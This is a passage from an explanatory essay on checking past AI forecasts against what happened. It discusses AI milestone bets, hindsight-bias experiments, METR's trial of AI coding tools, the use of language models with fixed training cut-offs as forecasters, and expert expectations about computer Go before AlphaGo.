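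Delay matters most when a bettor expects AI to transform or destroy the world, because money may be of little use by the time the winnings arrive. If a dollar won is worth only a fraction *d* of a dollar lost, the break-even probability rises to *a*/(*a* + *db*). For example, someone who is offered Helm-Burger's side of the 2030 bet and values a dollar won at a quarter of a dollar lost should refuse unless their probability is above 1,500/(1,500 + 125), or 92%. They could therefore refuse the bet even if they were 90% confident that the milestones were coming.

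Bettors can reduce this problem by paying the pessimist first. The economist Bryan Caplan paid Yudkowsky in advance in a bet about the end of the world, and Yudkowsky must repay him with winnings if the world survives to 2030. The terms of a separate bet between Caplan and Barnett, quoted on Caplan's blog Bet On It, required Barnett to pay $500 at the start and adjusted the amounts for expected inflation. But prepayment works like a loan, and a reader of the 2022 offer pointed out that someone who wants to borrow before a catastrophe may find a cheaper lender.

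Agreeing on terms is so hard that it determines which disagreements people bet on. Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for events that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, but they found no clean disagreement that would resolve in time. Barnett later concluded that nearly every milestone on his own list was badly chosen. For instance, the spending threshold would be reached if the existing trend in computing continued for another three and a half years, and programs could pass the APPS tests without being correct. When Helm-Burger's side gained ground, a reader proposed a second bet with a replacement for MATH. Barnett declined because he knew of no better dataset.

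The disagreements left after this process tend to be about test scores, which may have little to do with what the bettors care about. After conceding, Barnett still gave 2047 as his median date for AI to radically transform the human condition. One reader thought losing should have convinced him of the original claim about three to seven years. Barnett answered that he expected a long gap between AI doing well on benchmarks and AI transforming the world, so the bet had never tested that part of his view.

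#### What silence shows

Few people accepted the 2022 offer, although many LessWrong readers expected advanced AI soon. One reader wondered whether this meant that people did not believe what they said. Barnett suggested instead that most had not noticed how weak the benchmarks were.

The odds provide another explanation. Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a writer who had put the probability of dangerous AI at just over 30%, but their two bets were worth taking only at probabilities above 50% and 75%. A reader pointed out that someone could consistently hold the writer's view and refuse both. Barnett replied that the seven milestones were far easier than dangerous AI, so anyone who gave dangerous AI 30% should have given the milestones much more. That is a good argument for a higher probability, but it doesn't show that the probability should have been above 75%. Someone who put it at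 74% would refuse the 2030 bet, as would someone who put it at 5%.

Even the number of takers is uncertain, because a third reader had replied to accept and believed the bet was on, but Barnett had never confirmed it.

#### Bets that end early

Optimists about AI have done well in the bets described here. In this table, the implied probability is for AI reaching the milestone.

| Bet | Milestone | Implied probability | Status in December 2026 |
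|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy and Michie against Levy, 1968 | Program beats Levy at chess by 1978 | 50% | Levy won |
| Kurzweil against Kapor, 2002 | Computer passes a Turing test by the end of 2029 | 50% if they paid equally | Open |
| Alexander against Vitor, 2022 | AI draws three of five scenes correctly by June 2025 | 50% | Alexander declared victory in 2025 |
| Tomás B. against Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Two of seven milestones by 1 January 2026 | 50% | Conceded in 2023 |
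| Helm-Burger against Barnett and Besiroglu, 2022 | Two of seven milestones by 1 January 2030 | 75% | Conceded in 2023 |
| Besiroglu against Litt, 2025 | *Annals*-quality number theory papers by 2030 | 25% | Conceded in August 2026 |

The optimist came out ahead in four of the five bets that have ended, but two of those four depended on the same list of milestones. Counting only finished bets also favours optimists. A bet that AI will do something by 2030 can end in 2026 if AI does it or the doubter concedes, but a doubter who is right usually has to wait for the deadline, as Levy did for ten years. If many such bets run at once, the first to finish will mostly be optimists' wins, even if doubters win most of the rest.

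## When nobody wrote a forecast down

Most people who follow AI never bet on it, answer a survey about it or publish a prediction. After a milestone, they can still say what they remember expecting, and claims that "everyone saw it coming" or "nobody expected it" often rest on such memories. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested how reliable these memories are, mostly with events unrelated to AI.

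### Judging the past with the answer in hand

Baruch Fischhoff published the standard experiment in 1975, in a paper reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). Students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then gave probabilities for four possible outcomes, which for this war were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. One group read only the passage. Four other groups each read an extra sentence that presented a different outcome as the true one.

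Students without the extra sentence put the probability of a British victory at 34% on average, while those who had read that the British won put it at 57%. The average for a Gurkha victory was 21% without the extra sentence and 38% among students who had read that the Gurkhas won. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In all of them, students who had read that an outcome happened gave it a higher average probability than students who hadn't, and the difference averaged 10.8 percentage points.

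Some increase is reasonable, because the fact that something happened is evidence that it was likely. People go wrong when they believe they would have given the higher estimate beforehand. In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked students to answer as they would have if they had not known the outcome, and the probability they gave the reported outcome still rose by 9.2 points. In a third, students guessed how others who did not know the outcome had answered, and the probability rose by 8.7 points. This third task closely resembles saying, after an AI milestone, what the field had expected.

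Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated this fact's relevance 5.8 on a seven-point scale, while those who had read no outcome rated it 4.3. Similarly, a benchmark jump that seemed like one result among many in 2022 can seem like an obvious signal once a later model has won an Olympiad medal.

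On average, reading that an outcome had occurred roughly doubled its odds. If the superforecasters were affected equally, they would remember their 2.3% forecast for Olympiad gold as about 4.4%, and the surprise would shrink from 5.4 bits to 4.5. A 20% forecast would become 33%, with its surprise falling from 2.3 bits to 1.6. These figures are only illustrative, because forecasters may differ from students reading about a colonial war. Fischhoff also found a stronger effect for less likely outcomes, so the distortion could be larger for the milestones that surprised people most.

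### Misremembering one's own forecast

In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested people who had made real forecasts. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, students estimated the probability of fifteen possible outcomes of each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Fischhoff and Beyth later asked the same students, without warning, to reproduce their estimates. Students who could not remember were to give the probability they would have given at the time. Each student then said which events they believed had happened.

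Most students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had to events they believed had happened. This was true of 67% of students after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, although the difference is only borderline significant. The bias was weaker for events they believed had not happened. After two weeks, 64% remembered rating those events as less likely than they actually had, and after several months 51% did. People who look back on AI mostly discuss milestones that were reached, and the students' memories were more biased for events that they believed had happened.

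Individual shifts could be large. According to the line that Fischhoff and Beyth fitted to the typical answers, students who had given an event a 20% chance would remember giving it 61% if it happened. Few unlikely events happened, so this estimate rests on little data, but students also remembered fewer surprises than their original forecasts show. By their own account, 10% of the events they had originally given no chance and 16% of those they had given a 5% chance took place. Yet almost none of the events they remembered giving less than a 30% chance had happened. Someone who relied on those memories would conclude that the trips had held hardly any big surprises.

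Making a forecast did little to stop people from misremembering what they had expected. Fischhoff and Beyth also questioned students who had made no forecast before the trips, and compared their reconstructions with the other students' typical forecasts. For events believed to have happened, 69% of the students without forecasts showed the bias, compared with 74% of those who had made them. A researcher who privately settled on a number in 2022 but never wrote it down may therefore be about as prone to the bias as a colleague who never settled on one.

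### Research results that seem obvious

In 1977 Slovic and Fischhoff extended the work to scientific findings. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that all participants in their study read how some experiments were designed. Some also saw the actual results, while others considered the same results as hypothetical. Those who saw the actual results found them less surprising and thought them more likely to hold up if the experiment were repeated.

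Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated experiments from both the 1975 and the 1977 papers and found the bias each time. In the Gurkha-type experiment, with 890 participants, the effect was 0.60 standard deviations. With an effect that size, if you picked one person who knew the outcome and one who didn't at random, the one who knew would rate it as more likely about 66% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. For judgements of research results, FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* gives an effect of 0.40 with 608 participants.

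FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, which tracks replications of the 1975 paper, lists two failures, from 2024 and 2025, alongside the success by Chen and colleagues. Both failed replications also looked at depressive symptoms.

The wider literature supports a real but modest hindsight bias. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found an average correlation of 0.17, which it described as small. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. The two results are similar, since a correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations. Only 12 of the 95 studies in the second analysis were unpublished, so its average may be too high if other researchers did not publish null results.

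An effect of this size will probably bias a collection of sincere memories towards "I saw it coming", though it cannot show that any particular person is misremembering. Interviewing more people would not remove the bias, because they would share it.

### What helps, and how much

Warning people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. *I knew it all along* reports that the bias persisted in a 1977 experiment even though Fischhoff had told people about it and instructed them to avoid it.

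The best-supported remedy for hindsight bias is to explain how things could have turned out differently. Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew an experiment's result to explain how the opposite result could have occurred, which reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. *Hindsight Bias* (Roese and Vohs, 2012) describes a similar study of physicians who learned the correct diagnosis of a case. Those who first gave a reason for each competing diagnosis showed less bias, but still some.

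Asking for too many reasons can backfire. Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment on the Gurkha war in which people came to see an alternative outcome as more likely after listing two thoughts about it, but less likely if they had to list ten. Apparently they struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the alternative was implausible. Roese and Vohs recommend stopping at two or three.

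Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students, and found little hindsight bias in either. They suspect their procedure removed it, because every participant explained an alternative outcome before rating how surprising the real one was. This is plausible but untested, as they had no comparison group that skipped the explanation.

Expertise does not reliably protect against hindsight bias. The 1991 analysis found less bias among people familiar with the task, but the 2004 analysis, which defined expertise more strictly, found no relation. Roese and Vohs think the effect of expertise depends on feedback. Experienced baseball players, who see where every ball goes, misremembered their predictions in a batting simulator less than novices did. Political experts get sparse, ambiguous feedback. AI researchers who forecast distant milestones seem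 closer to the political experts, though those who forecast next month's benchmark scores may learn faster.

People also misremember when they changed their minds. Roese and Vohs report an experiment in which participants repeatedly estimated how likely an outcome was as events unfolded. Afterwards they recalled the pattern of their growing confidence well, but placed all of it too early. The events lasted less than a minute, so the finding may not apply to years of AI progress. If it does, a researcher who says "I was convinced by 2021" may correctly remember being convinced but get the date wrong, and the date is essential to a forecast.

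### Two claims that need dates

A single dated forecast can refute the claim that "nobody expected it", but refuting "everyone saw it coming" takes more evidence. "Everyone" here sensibly means "most people who knew the subject", so refuting the claim requires a reasonably representative sample of what those people believed.

Finding no expert who expected a milestone is weak evidence that nobody did. Suppose an interviewer picks 30 experts at random, has complete records of their views, and finds that none expected the milestone. As much as 10% of the field, or 300 people in a field of 3,000, could still have expected it, since a sample of 30 would miss a group that size about one time in 24.

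The forum commenter who called Olympiad gold "predictable" from METR's trend concluded only that it was "not unlikely", which a forecaster at 40% could also have said. The largest Manifold market already stood at 45%, so the calculation adds little to what traders had put on record. Another commenter in the thread said they had "forward-predicted" the result using METR's research, but gave no date, probability or link. They may well have done so, but without the original forecast, nobody else can tell whether they remember it accurately or with the hindsight distortion that Fischhoff and Beyth measured.

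*Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, a 2022 LessWrong post by a forecaster who writes as Jotto999, makes the same complaint about people who take credit for having been ahead of others on AI. Jotto999 asks for forecasts registered beforehand, with probabilities, in terms clear enough for others to agree on what happened, and enough of them to rule out luck. The post mainly criticized Eliezer Yudkowsky. His 16% for Olympiad gold, which he had recorded with Christiano earlier that year, meets the first three conditions. But it is only one forecast, and making enough of them to rule out luck is the hardest condition to meet when milestones take years to resolve.

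Neither the post nor the memory experiments show that someone without a written forecast was wrong. A person may have foreseen a milestone for good reasons and told only friends. Other people then have no grounds to give that person more credit than the many who would claim the same foresight afterwards.

### Collecting forecasts before the result

The surest way to avoid these disputes is to ask people what they expect before the result is known. In *Predict science to improve science* (2019), the economists Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt proposed that researchers routinely collect forecasts of their findings before releasing the findings. Readers could then compare a result with what experts expected, instead of deciding afterwards that it was obvious. A null result would also be more interesting if most experts had predicted a large effect.

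METR collected forecasts in advance for its trial of AI coding tools, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They supplied 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. For nearly all the tasks, a simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI. METR paid the programmers $150 an hour and checked their work from screen recordings.

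Experts in economics and machine learning also forecast the result after receiving a detailed description of the trial. The table converts each figure into the time a task would take with AI if it took 100 minutes without it.

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
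| Measured result | 119 |

All three groups expected AI to save time, but it slowed the work down. On a blog about the productivity research, Dubach gives a 95% confidence interval of 102 to 139 minutes. The exact slowdown is therefore uncertain, but the experts' forecasts are far outside that range.

Without those forecasts, the result could easily have seemed obvious. The programmers knew their code very well, many of them had never used the main AI tool before, and their projects had strict standards. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. But the experts had read about the projects and the developers' experience with AI before forecasting, and their forecasts were still off by nearly 60 percentage points. Anyone who now calls the slowdown predictable has to explain why people with much the same information didn't predict it.

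Each expert gave a single best guess rather than probabilities for different outcomes, so nobody can calculate how many bits of surprise the result carried. The group figures also don't rule out that a few individuals expected a slowdown.

After weeks of working with and without AI, the developers still believed that it had saved them about 20% of their time. This error differs from hindsight bias because they misjudged what had happened to them rather than misremembering a forecast. It is a reason to be careful with first-hand accounts in general. A programmer who says "I knew early on how much these tools helped" may be wrong about how much the tools helped as well as about when they knew.

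#### What METR has found since

In February, METR (2026) reported on a follow-up with newer tools. Developers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Newly recruited developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero effect.

METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than this. Some developers declined to take part, and according to Dubach 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the trial misses the largest savings. In its progress report for the month, METR (2026) concluded that recent models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial could no longer reliably measure the size of the speedup.

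METR then used a survey that asked people how much AI had increased the speed and value of their work around March 2026. METR (2026) calls surveys useful but flawed, mainly because respondents struggle with complicated questions about quantities. The developers in the first trial had the same difficulty, so any large gain that people report in such a survey needs support from another source.

None of this makes the experts' 2025 forecasts right, because they forecast the effect of early-2025 tools on the group of programmers described to them, and the follow-up tested later tools. A reader who first hears of the trial in late 2026, when AI is much more capable, may find the slowdown absurd or the experts sensible, but would be judging with knowledge that nobody had when the experts made their forecasts.

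### Extrapolating from old data

Once a milestone has arrived, it is too late to collect forecasts of it. One substitute is to fit a simple trend to only the data available before the event and see what it would have predicted. The result shows what someone could have foreseen, which may differ greatly from what people actually expected.

Even when using old data, an analyst knows the outcome while choosing the method. The Olympiad calculation gave 160 minutes, compared with the 90 minutes a contestant has for each problem. Its writer chose a three-month doubling time because mathematical answers are easier to check than other work. With the four-month doubling time that the writer gave for machine-learning tasks, the result after the same nine months would be only 95 minutes. With a three-month doubling time but without the assumed six-month lag between a model's existence and its release,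 it would be 40 minutes. Each choice can be defended, and together they determine whether a gold medal looks likely.

Anyone who extrapolates the playing strength of Go programs up to 2016 has to make the same choices. An analyst can limit this freedom by fixing the rule before looking at the milestone, then applying it to several others, including some that AI reached late or has not reached. Predicting every success is little evidence that a rule works if it also predicts successes that never came.

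A better test is to use the method on something that has not happened yet. A reader of the Olympiad comment asked its writer for a forecast on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks on which the best score was then 45%. The writer's method suggested more than 80% by the end of 2025, depending on when companies released new models. The best score turned out to be 72.6%, according to Epoch AI's corrected figure. The forecast was too high, but it correctly anticipated a large gain in under six months. This single test is modest evidence for the method, but it is better evidence than the Olympiad calculation because the writer could not adjust the assumptions to fit a known answer.

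### Interviewing people with documents in hand

A researcher can interview people to find out what they believed, rather than what they could have worked out. Roese and Vohs note that hindsight bias grows with time, so an interview soon after a milestone should be more reliable than one years later. The memory experiments also suggest that the interviewer begin by asking for two or three ways the milestone might not have happened, since this remedy has the best support.

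Dated documents help more because they reduce the reliance on memory. Emails, grant applications, lecture slides and hiring plans often show what someone expected even when they don't contain a forecast. If a laboratory leader applied in 2021 for five years of funding to reach a score that models passed in 2022, the application is evidence that the leader expected slower progress, though applicants may also choose safe goals. The interviewer can then ask what a passage meant and what else the person was considering, instead of asking them to recall a number.

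The choice of documents can reintroduce selection bias. People are likely to offer the email in which they were right, and may have forgotten the others. Asking for every document on the subject from a fixed period reduces the problem. It also helps to ask about milestones that didn't arrive, because someone with three emails predicting successes that happened and ten predicting successes that didn't was optimistic rather than unusually perceptive.

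Some past beliefs can't be reconstructed. Steinhardt relied on hallway conversations when he said that his colleagues would have done worse than the forecasters he had hired. Interviews could establish who took part in those conversations and what they worked on, but are unlikely to reveal the probabilities they would have given.

### Asking a model that stopped reading

Language models are a newer substitute. A model learns from text written up to some date, its *cut-off*, so in principle anyone today could ask a model with a 2015 cut-off new questions and get forecasts based on what was in print by then.

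The simplest version is to tell a current model to answer as if it were 2015. This repeats Fischhoff's second experiment with a model in place of the students, and there is no reason to assume a model can set aside what it has learned. A model with a real training cut-off at that date is better, but later knowledge can still get in. This *leakage* may come from training after the stated cut-off, web pages with an old date but newer text, or a search tool. Even if a search engine returns only pages from before a given date, it may rank them by what people later found important.

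*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, by Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), argues that such problems make it hard to trust reports that models forecast past events well. Even the choice of questions can cause leakage. Suppose someone in December 2026 collects questions of the form "Will AI do this before 2030?" and keeps those that already have an answer. Nearly all the answers will be yes, because a no usually can't be confirmed until 2030. Bets that end early favour optimists for the same reason. A model that always says yes would therefore look like an excellent forecaster.

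Training a model from scratch on old text alone closes some of these gaps. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, by He, Lv and colleagues (2025), describes a series of models, each trained only on text available by a certain date. When used to predict the next day's stock returns from financial news, they performed about as well as a much larger ordinary model, which suggests that leakage had given the larger model little advantage. That finding may not extend to AI milestones, because a famous AI victory is discussed in thousands of documents, while a model is unlikely to have memorised how individual shares moved on ordinary days.

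The History LLMs project at the University of Zurich goes further back, with models trained on text up to years such as 1913. Their training data should contain nothing about how the First World War began, unless some of it is misdated, such as an old book reprinted with a modern introduction. Researchers can look for such errors by asking a model about events after its cut-off. Correct details about those events show that later text leaked into the training data, but a model that fails a few such questions could still have been trained on text about the milestone in dispute. Models limited to old text also have less training data, so a poor forecast may reflect a weak model instead of an unpredictable event.

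Even a language model that had seen no text from after the forecast date would base its forecast on what people published, which is a biased sample of what they believed. The model's training also affects how it turns that text into a probability. Its forecast is therefore not evidence of what experts believed unless someone has shown that its forecasts match theirs.

Researchers could test this by giving a model with a training cut-off before May 2016 the survey questions that Grace and colleagues asked that year, then comparing its dates for the 32 milestones with the respondents' medians. The model should also do better than a crude guess based on how hard each task sounds, since Alexander suspects that many respondents answered that way. The model's answers should be scored against the experts' answers, not against what happened. If the experts gave a milestone a 10% chance, the model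 gave it 60% and it then arrived, the model's forecast would be better than theirs, but 60% would be a very poor estimate of what they had expected.

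## Go: what was expected before 2016

In January 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced that its program AlphaGo had beaten a professional Go player. In *AlphaGo*, the company's own account, Silver and Hassabis (2016) wrote that experts had expected this to take "at least another 10 years". Miles Brundage, a researcher who studies AI progress, soon disputed the claim in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016). He knew of no rigorous attempt to collect expert opinion on Go, and thought people were relying on cherry-picked remarks. The surviving records are scattered, but most are dated, so we can partly check who was right.

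Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. Strong amateurs hold *dan* ranks, starting at 1 dan, and professionals have a separate series that ends at 9 dan. In an uneven game, the weaker player starts with extra stones, called a handicap. Among amateurs, one stone makes up for about one rank, so the handicap a program needs is a rough measure of how far behind it is.

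AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion and a 2-dan professional, by five games to none between 5 and 9 October 2015. DeepMind kept the result secret until 27 January 2016. In March, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest players of the time, by four games to one. Science News' *Computer program bests world champion 4-1 in strategy game Go* reports that Lee had lost the match by 12 March. A strict judge might resolve a forecast about "the best player" in May 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, who was top of the world ranking according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*.

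### From a hundred years to a few

The most famous wrong forecast dates from 1997, a few months after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion. Piet Hut, an astrophysicist who enjoyed Go, told The New York Times that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go" and that it might take even longer (*To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game*, 1997). His reason was that a reasonably intelligent beginner could beat every existing program after a few months, which showed how weak the programs were but not how fast they were improving.

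Others expected faster progress. In the same year Darren Cook, a software developer, asked Go programmers and others when a program would reach 1 dan. John Tromp, a researcher and amateur player, found the answers so optimistic that he offered to bet $1,000 that no program would beat him in a ten-game match before 2011, according to computer-go.info. Cook accepted. Tromp won by four games to none in 2010, but lost a second match to a program called Zen in January 2012, about a year after the bet's deadline, as *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012) reports.

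Programs began to improve quickly after 2006, when programmers adopted *Monte Carlo tree search*, which plays out thousands of partly random games from the current position and favors the moves that most often lead to a win. In 2007 Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, thought a champion-level machine was about ten years away. But he doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role, according to a *Wired* article excerpted in *The Mystery of Go* (2014). His date was almost exactly right, but AlphaGo did use Monte Carlo tree search.

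Hearn made a more careful calculation in *How long until a computer beats a pro*, but it was less accurate. In August 2008 a program called MoGo, running on a supercomputer, beat an 8-dan professional with a nine-stone handicap. MoGo won 63% of its games against a copy with half the computing power, and Hearn took this doubling to be worth half a stone. A full stone would then need four times the computing power, or about four years of progress in hardware. The professional expected a hard game at eight stones, so the calculation put an even game 32 years away, around 2040. Hearn thought better algorithms might shorten this by a decade. He also wrote that ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable", which turned out to be much closer. Brundage cites research in which quantitative forecasts generally beat intuition, but Hearn's calculation assumed that the software would hardly improve.

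In 2011 the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in program strength and got a date of 2015, according to Brundage. That was a year too early. In *Rerun of the Tromp-Taylor bet* (2012), a very strong amateur was sure that no computer would beat him for twenty years. Two months later, a contributor to *Provocative Question* (2012) guessed that in six or seven years a program would beat a professional who had been given handicap stones, which would make programs clearly stronger than professionals by 2018 or 2019. Another contributor wrote that he had believed several programmers who expected tree search to reach its limit soon, but that he no longer knew what to expect.

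### The show of hands in 2012

In June 2012 the Association for Computing Machinery marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. The organisers expected 33 winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, to attend. During one panel, audience members raised their hands to show when they thought computers would beat humans at Go. Only one person chose "less than ten years", and AlphaGo beat Fan Hui three years and four months later. One viewer of a surviving recording concluded that world-leading computer scientists had done worse than random guessing. Some have taken the vote to mean that none of the 33 prizewinners got it right.

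The recording doesn't support that. The questioner started with distant dates and moved closer in ten-year steps, without making clear whether "fifty years" meant "about fifty years from now" or "within fifty years". New hands went up at fifty, which suggests some people took the question to mean "about". A fair number of people raised a hand at ten. Anyone who meant "within ten years" was right, and some may have lowered their hands at "less than ten" because they thought the questioner now meant something much sooner. It was also unclear which humans the computers had to beat, since programs could already defeat good amateurs.

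The audience had also just heard a strong argument for pessimism from Ken Thompson, who invented the Unix operating system and pioneered computer chess. Answering first, he recalled a similar poll at a computer chess championship around 1980, where everyone except him had been far too optimistic about when a machine would beat the world champion. He then gave a very pessimistic opinion about Go. Thompson's own forecast for chess had been 2011, fourteen years after Deep Blue's actual win in 1997. But his story made an early date for Go sound naive, and the audience laughed at the man who chose one.

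That man had not won a Turing Award, so not all the voters were prizewinners. Nobody has established which prizewinners were in the room or how any of them voted, and many people never raised a hand. Those who didn't may have expected computers to need more than a century, or may not have wanted to guess in public. The one successful forecaster said he had considered progress in areas such as facial expression analysis. If he meant that computers were getting better at recognising patterns, he had identified part of what made AlphaGo work.

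The poll gives some evidence that most people who voted expected to wait ten years or more. It cannot show what share of the audience they made up, or what Turing Award winners believed.

The concluding chapter of a book on *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error, addressed Go in 2012. It stated that such methods "can hardly be employed well" for games like Go, because it was very difficult to learn a *value function*, a rule for estimating who is winning. It added that it would be very interesting to find methods that could learn an accurate value function and still run fast. AlphaGo later did this with a neural network trained on games it had played against itself. We would code the passage, like a remark in a research paper, as a claim about the methods of 2012 that doesn't forecast a date. The chapter was too doubtful about reinforcement learning, but it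 correctly identified the need for a fast and accurate value function.

### How "maybe ten years" became a consensus

The best-known ten-year forecast came from Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone and helped introduce Monte Carlo tree search. Writing for *Wired* in 2014, Alan Levinovitz asked him when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom answered. "But I do not like to make predictions." Levinovitz thought even that might be too optimistic. He reported that almost all programmers expected computers to win eventually, but many Go players were unsure.

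Big Think's summary of the article said that "experts" predicted computer dominance was at least ten years away. The original prediction came only from Coulom, who made it reluctantly and said "maybe". DeepMind's announcement used nearly the same phrase as Big Think but doesn't name its experts, who may have included people besides Coulom.

Coulom's answer also left considerable room for an early win. If he meant a 50% chance within ten years, with the same chance each year, he gave about 12% to a win by March 2016, and Lee's defeat carried 3.1 bits of surprise. That is a large surprise, but events with a 12% chance should happen about one time in eight. If he meant that a win before 2020 was almost impossible, the surprise would be much greater.

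Nick Bostrom also wrote, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, that programs might beat the world champion in about ten years if they kept improving by about one dan a year. He based this on the public trend and did not claim any special knowledge of Go.

Some specialists gave no date. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, who had worked on a leading Go program, wrote in *Go-bot* (2014) that progress had slowed in the past few years but that programs would "eventually" match the best humans. Under the blog post that excerpted the *Wired* article, a reader asked whether anyone had tried combining deep neural networks with reinforcement learning. The reader predicted that this combination, which AlphaGo later used with tree search, would not produce the best results.

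Brundage writes that he and others had called Coulom's forecast too pessimistic well before the Fan Hui result was public. At a conference in 2015, he asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take, and Bowling said five years at most. Brundage also writes that game-AI experts at a gathering about a year before he wrote generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. He reported all of this after AlphaGo's first victory, to support his own argument, so hindsight bias could have affected what he remembered or chose to mention.

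### What DeepMind's founder knew

On 19 February 2015, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis gave a talk in Cambridge. Charles Matthews, who had taught him Go at university, described it on a Go forum the next day. Matthews (2015) wrote in *Go and AI* that Hassabis had announced that Go would be "a solved problem, in Artificial Intelligence terms, by about 2016". When readers asked what this meant, Matthews explained that the wording was his own. He was sure Hassabis had meant the level Deep Blue reached in chess, but said the only clear prediction was of dramatic progress.

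The post is valuable because someone outside the company wrote it nearly eight months before the Fan Hui match, but it doesn't give Hassabis's exact words or a probability. Most replies were sceptical. One member wanted to bet "a few grand" against the prediction, and another wrote that anyone who said such things about 2016 did not know what he was talking about. A third described how a neural network could suggest moves for a tree search to examine, which is roughly how AlphaGo worked, but was not convinced it would be enough.

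Four months later the same forum held a poll on when computers would reach 9 dan (phillip1882, 2015, *when do you think computers 9 dan?*). Twenty-one people voted: three for 2020, eight for 2025, six for 2030 and four for 2035 or later. The median was 2025. Nobody could have voted for 2016, because the earliest option was 2020. One participant argued that programs had improved in jumps, each from a new idea, and that it was too early to tell what neural networks would add.

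Hassabis had information that the forum members lacked, so he may not have been a better judge than they were. He knew how many people were working on the problem, how much computing power they could use and how fast their program was improving. Most earlier Go programs came from one or two people. DeepMind had a team of 15 to 20, and the largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, far more than any earlier program was reported to use. Brundage noted that the smallest version DeepMind tested was only slightly stronger than the best existing programs. People who extended the trend of earlier programs were forecasting what small teams would achieve with modest hardware, not what DeepMind could achieve.

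In February 2015, DeepMind's program played at about the level of Matthews, a British 3 dan, which was no better than existing programs. Outsiders would not have learned much from its strength alone. Its pace of improvement mattered more, and only DeepMind could see that.

In November 2015 Hassabis hinted in a video interview that his team had cracked Go, according to an article quoted in the British Go Association's *Go is the Game Machines Can’t Beat*. AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui the month before, so the hint was based on a result he already knew and shouldn't be counted as a forecast.

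Metaculus recorded public expectations in the last weeks before DeepMind announced its result. On 22 December 2015, a user asked whether an AI player would beat a professionally ranked human in 2016 (Adrian, 2015). The crowd's forecast seems to have been about 20% before the announcement, and it finished at 90%. Even 20% for a single year is much higher than the supposed consensus of a ten-year wait would imply. If the chance were the same every year, 20% a year would reach an even chance in about three years, while an even chance after ten years would mean only 7% a year.

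### Predictions for the match with Lee Sedol

After the announcement, forecasters knew that AlphaGo could beat a professional, but Lee Sedol was much stronger than Fan Hui. On 27 January, several people made predictions in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Jonathan Schaeffer, who had created a champion draughts program and co-written the 2014 article on Go, said he would bet on the human but that a program might reach the top "within a year or two". AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol less than two months later.

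The same article is also evidence about earlier expectations. Toby Manning, who refereed the Fan Hui match, said Go players had felt that professional level would take "another 10 years or so". Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that researchers "did not expect this to happen so soon". These are memories, and hindsight bias tends to make people remember events as more predictable than they were, so admissions of surprise are a little more credible than claims of foresight. However, some of these people may have been repeating what DeepMind had just announced.

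In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, a poll on a Go forum, 80 of 113 voters (71%) chose Lee, 23 (20%) chose AlphaGo and 10 thought it too close to call. The 20% is a share of votes, not an estimate of AlphaGo's chance of winning. If every voter had put that chance at 40%, all of them could still have chosen Lee. One voter explained in *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017) that people had known very little about the program when they voted.

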